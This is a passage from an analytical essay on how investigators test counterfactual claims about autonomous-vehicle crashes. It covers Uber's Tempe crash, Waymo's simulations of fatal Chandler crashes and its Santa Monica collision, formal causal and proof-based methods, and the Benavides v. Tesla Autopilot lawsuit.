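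All this evidence concerns an ordinary Volvo, but the car in Tempe also had Uber's driving system. Uber and Volvo had considered the two systems incompatible, because their radars used the same frequencies and the brake module had no rule for handling commands from both. Uber could not have left Volvo's automatic braking on without further engineering, which it did after the crash by changing its radar frequency and agreeing with Volvo on which system would take priority. The NTSB concluded that a standard XC90 "might have prevented or at least mitigated" the crash, which is about as much as the tests support.

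### Uber's later software

Uber simulated the crash using a version of its software from September 2018, six months after the crash, with Herzberg's known positions and details of the surroundings. The new version identified her as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact, when she was 88 metres away. It predicted that she would cross the road and began braking with more than 4 seconds left. Uber told investigators that this would have prevented the crash (Fortune, 2019), but the NTSB did not report repeating the test.

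The old software first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, more than a second earlier than the new version identified her. The new version's improvements were in recognition and prediction.

An open-loop replay of the recorded scene works well for testing that kind of improvement. Until the new software brakes, the car is exactly where it was in the recording, so its sensors would have received the same data. If the new version identifies Herzberg correctly during that stretch, it would probably have done so on the night of the crash. The replay cannot show whether she would have hurried, stopped or turned back on seeing the car slow down, which would require a closed-loop simulation with a believable model of a pedestrian. It is unclear from the published account whether Uber's simulation included such a model.

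The missing part matters less than usual here. With 4 seconds left, the car was about 250 feet away and needed only about 70 feet to stop at full braking. Even fairly gentle braking would have stopped it before it reached her, almost regardless of what she did. The claim that the crash would not have happened therefore depends mainly on whether the new software would have recognised her.

For the same reason, the test provides little evidence about Uber's other changes. The company had removed the one-second delay, raised the limit on how quickly braking builds up, and allowed hard braking to soften a crash as well as to prevent one. Software that starts braking 4 seconds early doesn't need these changes. Uber had also made the software keep an object's earlier positions when its label changed and treat jaywalking as possible. Either change alone might have prevented the crash, or the car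 might have needed both. Engineers could test this with an ablation, restoring each old rule in turn, then both together, and checking whether the simulated car hits the pedestrian each time.

A bigger worry is that Uber's engineers revised the software after studying this crash. Keeping an object's earlier positions should help with many objects, but better labelling is harder to judge. If the new training data included the crash recording, the software could have learned to recognise this woman with this bicycle on this road without getting much better at recognising anyone else. Uber could have tested for this with scenes its engineers had not used, such as other people pushing bicycles across other roads at night. Variants of the original scene, like Volvo's, would also have helped.

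A fair test must also count false alarms, because they were the reason for the delay. Uber reported no increase in unnecessary hard braking after removing the delay, but by then it was testing on a one-mile loop at no more than 25 mph, and sudden braking can be dangerous at higher speeds. Uber's records for the 18 months before the crash list 37 other crashes and incidents involving its cars in self-driving mode, and in 25 of them another vehicle hit the test car from behind. The new software might have saved Herzberg and caused a different accident elsewhere, which investigators could not detect by re-running one crash.

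### An attentive driver

The NTSB named the driver's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause of the crash. It concluded that if she had been attentive, she "would likely have had sufficient time" to avoid the collision or reduce its severity. The NTSB based this conclusion on a visibility test and a braking-distance calculation.

Four nights after the crash, a police officer drove the same car at 5 mph towards a colleague in dark clothing, who stood with a bicycle at points along Herzberg's likely path. The driver could see the colleague from 637 feet away. Investigators who visited the road at night found visibility considerably better than it appears in the dashboard video, where Herzberg becomes visible only about 2 seconds before impact.

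The officer driving knew that someone was standing in the road and, at 5 mph, had plenty of time to look. This is the same problem as with the briefed pilots in Toulouse. The test shows that Herzberg was visible, but not how soon a driver who wasn't expecting her would have noticed her.

The Board allowed for part of this difference. The car was still coming out of a curve when it first detected Herzberg, and drivers in a curve do not usually look beyond their own lane. The Board therefore also considered what the driver could have done from the start of the straight section, 3.9 seconds and 243 feet before the impact. It calculated that full braking within 1.9 seconds of that point would have stopped the car in time. Counting from the car's first detection of Herzberg, the driver had 3.5 seconds to brake fully.

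These figures are probably too cautious. The Board seems to have subtracted the 2.1 seconds needed to stop from the time remaining before impact. But a braking car takes longer to cover the same distance, so the driver could have started braking later. Using distances instead gives her about 2.6 seconds from the start of the straight section. That is a reasonable time for an alert driver to notice someone in the road and brake, which strengthens the Board's conclusion.

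It is fair to judge the driver by whether she was attentive, since Uber's rules banned phone use and she was streaming a television show. That standard is much less useful for designing a safer system, because a company cannot ensure that a driver stays attentive. The NTSB described people as very poor at monitoring automation for failures, and called her distraction a typical effect of complacency. Uber could have kept the second operator it had removed from its cars about five months earlier, or installed the system it added after the crash, which sounds a chime when a driver looks away for several seconds. The Board considered both to be improvements, but reported no test of whether either would have prevented this crash. The driver's last look down lasted about five seconds, so whether a chime would have come in time depends on how long the system waits before sounding it.

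### A causal model of the crash

The crash happened because the software, Volvo's automatic braking system and the driver all failed as safeguards. Unlike in a case of overdetermination, each failure passes the but-for test, because Herzberg would probably have survived if any one of the three had worked.

*Designing Accountable Systems* (Kacianka, 2021) expresses this as a structural causal model, a set of equations that calculate each variable from its causes. Every variable is either true or false. U means that Uber acts, and V means that Volvo's brake is enabled. D, S and E mean that the driver, the software and the emergency brake, respectively, act to change the car's path. T means that the path changes, and P means that the car hits the pedestrian.

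```
S = U
E = V if U is false; otherwise E is false
T = S or E or D
P = not T
```

Kacianka starts with U, V and D all false. Nothing changes the car's path, so it hits the pedestrian. To test the driver's role, we change D to true and keep U and V false. T then becomes true and there is no collision, so the driver's inaction was a cause.

Kacianka also considers a car that ignores its driver, for which the third equation becomes T = S or E. Changing D to true now makes no difference, so the driver is not a cause. Her behaviour is the same in both models, and the result differs only because that equation changed. In another design, the driver's input goes through the software, so S = U or D. She is then a cause again, provided the software cannot override her.

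The choice of equation depends on how the car worked. Uber's driver could take control at any moment by braking, steering or accelerating, so the third equation should include D for Tempe. Including it establishes that her input would have affected the car, but not whether anyone could reasonably expect a person in her job to stay alert. Kacianka treats causation as necessary but not sufficient for accountability. The paper also observes that keeping a human in control may appeal to manufacturers because it leaves them less clearly accountable for the machine's wrong decisions.

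The model misrepresents Uber's role because it uses one variable, U, to represent two facts. When U is true, Uber's software changes the car's path and Volvo's brake is off. In the real crash, the brake was off but Uber's software did not change the path in time, and the equations rule out that combination. They allow a collision only when U, V and D are all false. Changing V to true then prevents the collision, so the model counts Volvo as a cause, even though Volvo had supplied a brake and Uber's system had turned it off.

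We can fix this by giving Uber's two roles separate variables. Let X mean that Uber turns off Volvo's brake, and let S no longer depend on U:

```
E = V and not X
T = S or E or D
P = not T
```

In the actual crash V and X were true, while S and D were false. Changing one at a time gives:

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Uber leaves Volvo's brake on (X false) | No collision |
| Uber's software reacts (S true) | No collision |
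| The driver reacts (D true) | No collision |
| Volvo supplies no brake (V false) | Collision |

Volvo is no longer a cause, and Uber appears twice.

Even the repaired model is crude. The driver did try to steer, but only 0.02 seconds before the impact, so D has to mean that she reacted in time. We can determine what counts as "in time" only by reconstructing the speeds and distances. The model also assumes that each safeguard always works, although the car still hit the pedestrian in three of Volvo's 20 simulated variants with its brake. Finally, the model leaves out the road's design. The median beside the crash site had a brick pattern that looked like a footpath, and the city later replaced the bricks with rocks. Investigators could not establish how Herzberg reached the median, so nobody can say whether rocks would have kept her from crossing there.

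### Questioning a program by proof

Kacianka's equations are a person's summary of how a system works, but investigators who have the actual program can sometimes prove what it would have done. *'Put the Car on the Stand'* (Judson, Elacqua and colleagues, 2023) presents a method and a tool, called soid, for doing this. The title refers to cross-examining a program as a lawyer would a witness.

The investigator picks a critical moment from the car's log, for example when another car was at position 1.376 with its right turn signal on. She then changes these facts or replaces them with a range, such as any position between 1.0 and 1.5. The tool runs the program with symbols in place of the uncertain values. Whenever the code could branch either way, the tool follows both branches and records the conditions that lead to each. This technique, called symbolic execution, produces a logical formula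 that describes everything the program could do in those scenarios.

An automated theorem prover then checks a statement of this form:

(scenario and not the actual event and program) → behaviour

If the investigator asks whether the car *would* have moved, the prover searches for a scenario in which the car stays still. If none exists, the car would always have moved. If she asks whether the car *might* have stayed still, the prover needs to find only one such scenario, which it shows her. She can use each answer to choose her next question. A proof covers every position between 1.0 and 1.5 that the program can represent, while a simulator can test only a sample of them.

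Judson and colleagues tried this on three cars at a simulated intersection. All three ran the same code but had learned to drive from different rewards. Training penalised the standard car heavily for crashing, rewarded the impatient car only for speed, and rewarded the pathological car for causing crashes. In the same situation, each one drove into the intersection and collided with a car that had signalled right but went straight. The log of the crash could not distinguish them, but counterfactual questions could:

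| Car | Might it have waited if the other car's signal had been different? | Might it have waited if the signal and position had both been different? |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Yes | Yes |
| Impatient | No | No |
| Pathological | No | Yes |

The questions about the signal alone took about 8 seconds each, and those that included a range of positions took two to five minutes.

Investigators can also use the method to find faults outside the learned part of a system. In one example, a decision tree classified people's health risk correctly from the numbers it received, but the surrounding program had mixed up metric and imperial units. Uber's rule of discarding an object's earlier positions is a similar fault, because it is applied after the system labels objects and before it plans the car's path. With access to the code, investigators could take the labels from the Tempe record as given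 and try to prove that the car would have braked if the rule had been different.

Such a proof would not establish that Herzberg would have lived, because the method determines only what the program would decide. It has no model of the surroundings, so it holds everything outside the car fixed from the critical moment. It also assumes that the log is accurate and that the program always gives the same output for the same input, so the current tool cannot analyze a system that makes random choices.

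The method also cannot handle deep neural networks, which many modern self-driving systems use to recognise objects. The three simulated cars were learned models, but they did not contain deep networks. Judson and colleagues leave these to future work and suggest combining their method with existing tools for proving properties of networks. Many networks can be rewritten as a long series of "if" statements, but the number of possible paths grows extremely fast. Fifty statements with two outcomes each allow more than a quadrillion combinations. Many of these can never occur, but in the intersection tests the running time rose from seconds to minutes when the number of paths went from three to 19.

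The investigator would also have to express her question in terms of the network's inputs. In the intersection tests, she could do this by changing one variable from "right" to "straight". To ask whether the Tempe car would have recognised Herzberg without her bicycle, the investigator would have to specify how every laser reflection and camera pixel would have changed, and any proof would depend on the accuracy of that description.

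## Waymo: putting a different driver into the same crash

Investigators cannot yet prove what a car that relies on deep neural networks would have done, so they have to run its software to find out. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, has done this for a decade of fatal crashes between human drivers, replacing one driver at a time with its own system. It has also done the reverse, replacing its software with a model of an attentive human driver. In January 2026, after one of its cars hit a child in Santa Monica, the company used such a model to argue that a human would have hit her harder.

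### Rebuilding the crashes in Chandler

For *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes* (2021), Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues started with all 107 fatal crashes between 2008 and 2017 in Chandler, Arizona, where Waymo runs a driverless taxi service. They obtained usable records for 91 of them. They then excluded road users whom the software could not replace, such as motorcyclists and truck drivers, and roads with a speed limit above 45 mph, which left 72 crashes and 91 drivers.

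An outside engineering firm reconstructed the crashes from police reports, photographs, witness statements and, in some cases, data recorders. The firm did not know that Waymo would use its work, or why. For each crash, it produced a single account of how everyone had moved before the impact. Waymo loaded these movements into its simulator and had its February 2021 software drive. The simulator imitates the range, field of view and delays of the sensors on Waymo's cars.

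Suppose the original driver was going 20 mph over the limit when another car ran a stop sign. If Waymo simply swapped in its software, which keeps to the limit, its car would start from the same point but reach the intersection later, perhaps after the other car had gone. The simulation would show no crash, although the software had not avoided anything. Waymo therefore calculated where and when the two cars would collide if neither reacted, and timed its own car to arrive at that place and moment. It started its car far enough back that the other car was still out of sensor range.

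Because of this alignment, the simulation shows how Waymo's software would have handled the same conflict. It doesn't show what would have happened that night if the software had been driving, since the car might have passed through the intersection at a different moment. The simulation's result is more useful to an engineer, because nobody can rely on lucky timing. The but-for test in court, however, concerns the actual night, so a death avoided by lucky timing would count as much as one avoided by good braking.

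### What happened in the simulations

Scanlon and colleagues divided the drivers by role. The initiator made the first unexpected move, such as turning left across traffic, and the responder had to deal with it. The labels do not assign legal fault.

| Driver replaced | Simulations | No collision | Less severe collision | Unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initiator | 52 | 52 | 0 | 0 |
| Responder | 39 | 32 | 4 | 3 |

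The perfect score for initiators required only normal driving. The human initiators had run red lights, drifted out of their lanes or turned into gaps that were too small, and a system that obeys signals and keeps to its lane avoids such crashes. The result is evidence that the software does not repeat these human errors. The simulations do not test for errors that only the software would make, because every crash in the sample began with a person's mistake.

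The responder results are more informative. The software avoided all ten of the crashes in which a pedestrian had made the unexpected move. It avoided 32 crashes in total, 20 of them without needing to brake or swerve hard, often because it had slowed down early. In the three unchanged cases, another vehicle hit the car from behind, once while it waited at a red light, once as it pulled away and once while it drove at a steady speed.

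In the four less severe collisions, a vehicle turned left in front of Waymo's car at the last moment. The largest reduction in the car's impact speed was from 39 to 13 mph. The smallest was from 43 to 35 mph, in a crash with a motorcycle, where the estimated risk of serious injury fell from 48% to 37%. The researchers did not estimate the risk of death, so the results don't show how many of the people killed in these four crashes would have lived.

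### How far to trust the simulator

Waymo's software is partly random, so the researchers ran every case five times and reported the worst result. The randomness mattered little for these crashes, since no case switched between a crash and a miss from one run to another, and the injury estimates hardly changed.

Errors in the reconstructions are a bigger problem, and repeating a simulation does not reduce them. If a reconstruction has a car turning half a second too early, all five runs contain the same mistake. Volvo had varied the pedestrian's path in its Tempe simulations, but Waymo used one version of each crash, except where it did not know the timing of a traffic light. Scanlon and colleagues acknowledge that some of the avoided intersection crashes were near misses, which slightly different speeds or positions could have turned into collisions. Similar changes could also have prevented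 some of the collisions. This uncertainty matters less for the 20 cases that needed no hard braking, because the software had time to spare.

The other driver in these simulations never reacts. The researchers consider this assumption conservative because real drivers often brake before a crash, and they are probably right in most cases. But a driver who notices a car braking can also make things worse, for example by stopping halfway through a turn that would otherwise have cleared the intersection. The reconstructions also omit most of the surrounding traffic, which might have hidden the turning car or rear-ended Waymo's car when it braked. The simulated sensors perform at their average level, and every crash with recorded road conditions took place on a dry road.

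The outside firm did not know what its reconstructions were for, which guards against bias in them. That safeguard does not cover the later steps, where Waymo supplied the simulator, the driving software and the analysis. The crashes also become less useful as a test over time, because Waymo considers any crash it learns about for its own collection of test scenarios, and later versions of its software may have been refined using these crashes.

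### A model of an attentive human

Some of the human responders in Chandler may have been distracted or drunk, so outperforming them does not show that the software outperforms a good driver. For that comparison, Waymo uses a computer model called NIEON ("Non-Impaired driver with Eyes ON the conflict"), which mainly predicts when a person would react. It is based on the idea that drivers try to minimise surprise, so they respond when events depart from what they expected (Waymo, 2026).

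Kusano et al. (2023), in *Comparison of Waymo RO Crash Data*, note that the model was fitted to near-crashes in which the driver was already looking at the hazard. No real driver can always do that, so NIEON is a demanding standard for reactions.

Waymo ran NIEON on the Chandler responder crashes, leaving out those in which another vehicle hit the car from behind. According to The Robot Report, the human model prevented 62% of the collisions and reduced the risk of serious injury by 84%, while Waymo's software prevented 75% and reduced the risk by 93%. The prevention percentages fit a set of 16 crashes: the 12 that the software avoided by braking or swerving hard and the four it only made less severe. If that is the set, the software prevented 12 collisions and the human model prevented 10, a small difference given how many of the outcomes were close.

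The comparison also covers only part of driving. *Collision avoidance effectiveness*, the paper that describes it, explains that NIEON, the imaginary human, begins the conflict at the speed and position that Waymo's software chose, so only the reaction differs. This isolates the effect of the reaction but leaves out whether a person would have approached more slowly or faster, which became important in Santa Monica.

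### The collision in Santa Monica

At about 8:30 a.m. on 23 January 2026, a Waymo car with nobody inside hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school. The fullest official account is the NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). The car had just dropped off a passenger at the school and was driving north at 17 mph. Five vehicles were queued in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the last one, went around its front and quickly crossed between that vehicle and a large Chevrolet Suburban. The car braked but hit her near its front-right headlight. She fell, then walked to the kerb with minor injuries.

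In *A Commitment to Transparency and Road Safety* (2026), Waymo said its car detected the child as soon as she began to emerge and slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Responds Regarding Child Hit By Robotaxi* (2026) quotes the company's counterfactual claim that a fully attentive human "in this same situation" would have hit her at about 14 mph. According to *Waymo says it built a better benchmark for comparing robotaxis to humans* (2026), that figure came from Waymo's earlier model of a human driver, not the successor it introduced in June.

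The claim about reactions is plausible. If both drivers brake at about 8 metres per second squared, a human who starts braking only about a quarter of a second later than the software would hit her at 14 mph instead of 6 mph. Software that watches in all directions could easily react that much faster than a person.

But "this same situation" includes Waymo's car already travelling at 17 mph. If a driver with the human model's slower reaction had approached at 12 mph, and the girl had appeared at the same distance, the car would have stopped just before reaching her, on the same rough assumptions. Approaching 5 mph slower would have helped her more than the software's faster reaction. She had also almost crossed the car's path, since she came from its left and was hit near its right headlight. If she had kept going, a car that arrived a moment later might have missed her without stopping.

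An attentive human might have been driving faster or slower than 12 mph. The speed limit where the car hit her was 25 mph, and many drivers would have gone faster than Waymo's car. But there were also reasons to drive slowly. When NHTSA (2026), the US road safety regulator, opened its investigation, its notice listed other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. Investigators could measure how fast people drive past that school at drop-off time, which would be better evidence than a model that takes the human driver's speed from the car under investigation.

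ABC News' *Federal officials investigate after Waymo self-driving vehicle strikes child near elementary school* (2026) reports that NHTSA is asking much the same question. The regulator will examine whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" given the school and the young pedestrians. A car can fail that test even if it reacts perfectly once a child appears, because caution includes how it was driving beforehand.

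Santa Monica Next's *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* argues that the car had probably been breaking a 15 mph school limit moments before the crash. The NTSB places the collision about 40 feet beyond the end of the 15 mph zone, which the car would cover in 1.6 seconds at 17 mph. But the car had recently turned from a stop sign and could have been accelerating. The preliminary account does not give its speed inside the zone, so whether it broke the limit there is unresolved. The NTSB had not determined a probable cause when it published that account in March, and both federal investigations were still open in June.

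### A model that can slow down early

Waymo's newer model, ReD (Reference Driver), could address the gap in the Santa Monica claim. NIEON mainly predicts when a person reacts, while ReD also models whether they brake or swerve and can simulate slowing down before a conflict begins.

*Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström et al., 2026) describes the joint research by Delft University of Technology and Waymo behind the simulated driver. The driver keeps predicting what nearby vehicles will do and adds up its surprise when its current plan looks bad. When the total reaches a threshold, it makes a new plan. In one example, the car in front brakes suddenly. The model takes 0.6 seconds to perceive this, another 0.6 to accumulate enough surprise and 0.2 to move its foot, for a total of 1.4 seconds.

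The researchers set the model's parameters by hand to match human behaviour in two kinds of conflict, then tested it on a third without changing them, which is a sensible check against overfitting. But the choice of parameters can determine whether the reference human crashes. In one scenario, an oncoming car entered the driver's lane at an angle that left no obvious escape. Most people who faced it in a driving simulator crashed, and the model crashed in 82% of its runs. When the researchers had the model evaluate ten times as many possible manoeuvres, it crashed in 52%.

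All three kinds of conflict involved two cars, and the other car never responded to the driver. The study therefore offers little direct evidence about how an attentive person drives past a school, where the hazard is a child who has not yet appeared. ReD would be a better tool than NIEON for re-examining the Santa Monica crash, but researchers would first have to compare it with real drivers passing parked cars and children.

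### Crash rates on real roads

Waymo's cars have now driven far enough that their actual crash rates can be used to check the simulations. Waymo reports 81% fewer injury crashes than its human benchmark, and 90% fewer crashes with a serious injury or worse. The benchmark is an estimate of how many crashes human drivers would have over the same distance in the areas where Waymo operates. The comparison counts crashes regardless of fault.

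These figures are similar to the Chandler result, in which the software avoided a collision in 84 of 91 simulations. This is reassuring, but the comparison is loose because the newer figures come from different software, several cities and mostly less severe crashes. They also include crashes caused by Waymo's own errors, which the Chandler sample could not contain. Simulation remains hard to replace for fatal crashes. Scanlon and colleagues cite estimates that a direct statistical comparison would take more than 10 billion miles of driving.

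Differences in roads could distort the comparison. The reduction in injury crashes ranges from 62% in Los Angeles to 89% in San Francisco, so the result depends a good deal on where the cars drive. The time of day also matters. Waymo's *Not All Miles are Equal* (2026) contrasts a Tuesday morning commute on a highway with downtown nightlife at 2 a.m., and presents two studies meant to account for such differences. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Gets Scientific* (2026) objects that the company does not seem to compare its cars with newer human-driven cars, which have better driver assistance, so some of the apparent benefit of the software could come from driving a modern car. Weather could also inflate the apparent benefit if the company keeps its cars parked in storms while people continue to drive.

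Differences in reporting can bias the comparison the other way. In 41% of the collisions Waymo had to report to the regulator, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, the impact changed the vehicle's speed by less than 1 mph. Human drivers often don't report such minor collisions, so counting them would make Waymo look worse than it is. The company says it cannot estimate a comparable human rate with much certainty. Injuries and airbag deployments are harder to overlook, so they allow a fairer comparison.

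None of these problems is likely to fully explain a difference as large as 81%. But even a perfect comparison would not establish what a human would have done in Santa Monica, and the formula for the probability of necessity shows why. The formula can first be applied to crashes involving human drivers, with Waymo's software as the new design. If the software has 81% fewer injury crashes, and the comparison is as good as a randomised experiment, the software would have prevented at least 81% of human drivers' injury crashes.

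For Santa Monica we have to swap the designs, because the failure happened with Waymo's software and the alternative is a human. The alternative has the higher failure rate, so the lower limit on the probability that a human would have missed the girl is zero. Since crashes are rare with either driver, the upper limit is 100%. The crash rates are a good reason to prefer the software for the next million trips, but they are compatible both with a human certainly missing the girl and with a human certainly hitting her.

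An overall crash rate can also hide a specific fault. Waymo's cars repeatedly passed stopped school buses with flashing red lights, and the company issued a software recall in December 2025. Waymo reported no collisions from these violations, so they would not have affected its crash rate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that on 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the fix had worked. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* adds that most of the reported incidents occurred after the date on which Waymo said all its cars had the corrected software.

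The fix did not stop every violation. It is harder to tell whether it reduced them, because nearly a year had passed since that date, and the number of cars and the attention paid to them may both have grown. To find out, the regulator would need to compare the number of violations per encounter with a stopped bus before and after the change.

### Searching for the smallest change

In all these simulations, a person chose what to change. *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems* (Yaacov, Elimelech and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that automates that choice. Given a simulated crash, the method searches for a smallest set of obstacles whose removal would change the outcome.

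The method handles overdetermination, where more than one set of causes is enough to produce the same outcome, so testing one change at a time can miss a cause. In the paper's example, a car controlled by a neural network drives along a track and hits obstacle 6. Obstacles 3, 5 and 6 are enough to cause this crash, and so are obstacles 1, 5 and 6. Removing only obstacle 3 doesn't prevent the crash, because obstacle 1 is still there, but removing both 1 and 3 does.

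With 19 obstacles there are more than half a million combinations, so the method first tries 50 random removals. It scores each obstacle by the smallest removal that included it and changed the outcome, so an obstacle scores one half if that removal was a pair. It then removes obstacles in order of their scores until the outcome changes, and puts back any that made no difference. The researchers did not allow it to remove the obstacle that the car had hit, because that would have been a trivial answer.

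Yaacov and colleagues tested the method on 100 crashes for each of 15 track designs in two driving simulators. On average it needed fewer runs than a systematic search in every setting, but the reduction varied widely. The average fell from 300 runs to 66 in one setting in LiteRacer, the simpler simulator, but only from 340 to 324 in one setting in the more realistic MetaDrive. They also used the method to find similar scenes without the original crash, by moving the obstacles it had identified. With 400 runs per crash, this succeeded every time in LiteRacer. In MetaDrive it sometimes failed, but it succeeded more often than random search and an earlier machine-learning method. The scenes it found were also closer to the original in almost every setting.

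The method is limited as a way to investigate a design because it changes the scene but not the driving software. Applied to Santa Monica, it might find that the collision would not have happened without the Suburban, which is true but gives Waymo nothing to fix. Engineers could try the same search on design settings, such as the approach speed near schools or the braking threshold. They would have to check the results carefully, because the method counts any different outcome as a change, including a crash into another obstacle. It also assumes that obstacles stay where they are, which is unrealistic in traffic, and that the same scene always produces the same result, which is false for a system that behaves partly at random.

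### Which alternatives belong in court

The smallest change that would have prevented a crash may be one that nobody could fairly expect a person to make. In *Anticipating the risks and benefits of counterfactual world simulation models*, Kirfel, MacCoun and colleagues consider future AI tools that would rebuild an accident from video and other evidence and show how it could have gone differently. They argue that simulated people should meet stricter standards than simulated objects. An alternative action has to be reasonable for that person in that place, allowing for disabilities and for how people behave under pressure. For example, it would be unreasonable to expect a pedestrian to predict exactly how a speeding car will move. A simulation in which a driver swerves across a double yellow line would need an explicit justification, even if the swerve would have saved someone.

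They also worry that realistic video persuades people too easily. They recommend featureless figures, partly because a tool that fills in missing details may draw on stereotypes, such as careless teenagers staring at phones. They would show several possible outcomes, each labelled with its uncertainty, instead of a single polished film. For a question such as "what if the driver had gone slower?", the tool should show the assumed reduction in speed and when it began.

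Kirfel and colleagues propose giving both sides in a lawsuit equal access to the simulation and letting each run the other's version with different assumptions. Waymo has released the research code behind ReD, but under a non-commercial licence for uses such as research and teaching, which may not cover an expert witness. If the Santa Monica collision came to trial, equal access would let the girl's lawyers take the model that produced the 14 mph figure and rerun it with a slower approach speed.

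## Benavides v. Tesla: recovered crash data and the legal test of an alternative design

In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a federal lawsuit over a fatal 2019 crash in Florida, the victims' lawyers spent years obtaining the evidence. In August 2025, a jury ordered Tesla to pay $243 million. A person was driving the car, and most of the design changes the plaintiffs proposed would have saved the victims only by changing how he behaved. The jury therefore had to consider how he would have responded to a different design, a problem that hardly arose when Uber tested its later software on the Tempe crash.

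### A dropped phone on Card Sound Road

On the night of 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S along Card Sound Road, a two-lane rural road in Key Largo. He had switched on Autopilot, a driver-assistance system that steers within the lane and controls the car's speed but requires the driver to watch the road. Autopilot's cruise control was limited to 45 mph there, so McGee pressed the accelerator and reached 62 mph. He dropped his phone and bent down to get it. The road ended at a T-intersection with a stop sign and a flashing red light. The car went straight through and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, died, and her boyfriend Dillon Angulo was badly hurt.

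These facts come from the *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), in which Judge Beth Bloom of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida decided what the jury would hear. McGee never denied his part in the crash. He agreed that he would have had a clear view of the intersection for at least 1,000 feet, or 11 seconds at his speed, and he knew that the car would not stop at stop signs by itself. But he testified that he thought of Autopilot as a "copilot" and expected it to stop for a parked car.

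Autopilot was still steering, so Tesla's position that the crash "had nothing to do with" Autopilot, quoted in Michigan Public's *A lawsuit against Tesla and its driver-assistance technology goes to trial* (2025), was too strong. McGee had overridden the cruise control by pressing the accelerator, and 66 seconds before the impact the display showed a warning that the cruise control would not brake. The two sides disagreed about whether pressing the pedal had also disabled the automatic emergency brake.

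### The missing file

Most modern cars have an event data recorder, which saves a few seconds of readings in a serious crash. In 2019, US rules required these recorders to save five seconds of speed, accelerator and brake data, at two readings a second. Such data can establish that a driver never braked, but not what the car's cameras captured or how its software interpreted it. Driver-assistance logs cover more, such as when the system was on and which warnings it gave. Manufacturers design these logs for their own use, and outsiders often need the manufacturer's help to read them.

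When it crashed, McGee's car also created a much larger file containing video and data from the Autopilot computer. The plaintiffs' experts concluded that the car had sent this file to Tesla within minutes and then deleted its own copy. For years, Tesla said it did not have the file. The Washington Post reported in August 2025 that a hacker known as greentheonly, working for the plaintiffs, had recovered the data from the car's Autopilot computer. This was possible because deleting a file usually leaves its contents in memory until something overwrites them. Tesla then found a copy on its servers.

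Electrek, a trade news site, says that Tesla lied to keep the data from the plaintiffs and the authorities. In its post-trial motion, Tesla (2025) called this a "false narrative" and pointed out that the judge had rejected the claim that it withheld or destroyed evidence in bad faith. Either way, the plaintiffs obtained central evidence only because someone outside the company knew how to look for it.

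The plaintiffs' experts relied on a video of the drive with the software's detections drawn on top. The car had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, yet it gave no collision warning and did not brake. This shifted the argument from whether the car could detect the danger to how Tesla should have designed it to respond.

Even this record had important gaps. Autopilot displayed a visual alert and shut itself off 1.65 seconds before the impact, but the data did not record why. Mary Cummings, one of the plaintiffs' experts, could not tell whether Autopilot had suppressed the emergency brake or the brake had failed on its own. The car sensed McGee's hands on the wheel for the last 20 seconds, but it did not measure where he was looking.

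### Would Autopilot have been off?

The plaintiffs argued that Tesla should have limited Autopilot to the roads it was designed for, monitored drivers more strictly, and made the car warn or brake for the obstacles it had detected. Showing that any one of these changes would have prevented the crash requires, in most cases, two counterfactual claims: what the car would have done and what McGee would have done.

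| Design change | Effect on the car that night | What McGee would have had to do |
|---|---|---|
| Autopilot works only on suitable roads | Autopilot off | Watch the road because he was driving unaided |
| Week-long lockout for inattention | Autopilot off, depending on the rule | The same |
| Camera that tracks the driver's eyes | Probably an earlier warning | Respond to it |
| Collision warning for detected obstacles | Warning a few seconds before impact | Look up and brake |
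| Automatic braking for detected obstacles | Braking a few seconds before impact | Nothing, if the brakes overrode the accelerator |

The claim about the car is easiest to establish for the design that limits Autopilot to certain roads. Tesla's manual said the steering feature was for highways and limited-access roads, and Card Sound Road was neither. The car could identify the type of road it was on, so Tesla could have made Autopilot unavailable there.

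A lockout is more complicated because Autopilot already had a penalty, called a strikeout, that switched it off for the rest of the drive if a driver ignored repeated warnings to hold the wheel. McGee had 23 strikeouts in the three months he owned the car. He often pulled over, shifted into Park and back into Drive, and had Autopilot working again, on average within two and a half minutes. On the night of the crash, he had already received one strikeout and was one warning away from another.

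Alan Moore, the plaintiffs' other expert, said that a one-week lockout for each strikeout would have prevented the crash. Tesla objected that such a rule would have changed the timing of all the earlier strikeouts, so nobody could say whether Autopilot would have been available that night. Judge Bloom called the objection persuasive but let Moore testify. However, if McGee had otherwise driven as he did, Autopilot would have been off either way, because he would have been locked out by an earlier strikeout or by the one on that drive. A far milder change, making a strikeout persist after a shift into Park, would have had the same effect.

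The timing does matter under a more lenient rule, such as the lockout after three strikeouts that Moore also mentioned. McGee averaged one strikeout every four days. If they came at random at that rate, he would have had about 12 days of use before each seven-day lockout, a cycle of 19 days. The chance that he was already locked out on the night of the crash is then 7 in 19, and the chance that the strikeout on that drive would have been his third is another 4 in 19. Together these make 58%, so the claim about the car alone is only slightly more likely than not to be true.

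### Would McGee have been watching the road?

The claim about McGee is much harder to support. Moore conceded that even without Autopilot, McGee could have been distracted by his phone and hit the Tahoe, as other drivers have run that stop sign. Cummings said it would be "speculative" to claim that he would not have used his phone. She knew of no study showing that drivers with Autopilot reach for dropped objects more often.

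The experts relied mainly on McGee's record. Autopilot had warned him about inattention roughly every 10 miles, and he used it for 84% to 91% of his driving time. The judge accepted that he was probably more distracted with Autopilot on, because without it he would have had to steer or risk leaving the lane. That inference is sensible, but the log can't be used to test it, because strikeouts happen only when Autopilot is on. There was no matching count for the hours when McGee drove unaided, though a camera in the car could have supplied one.

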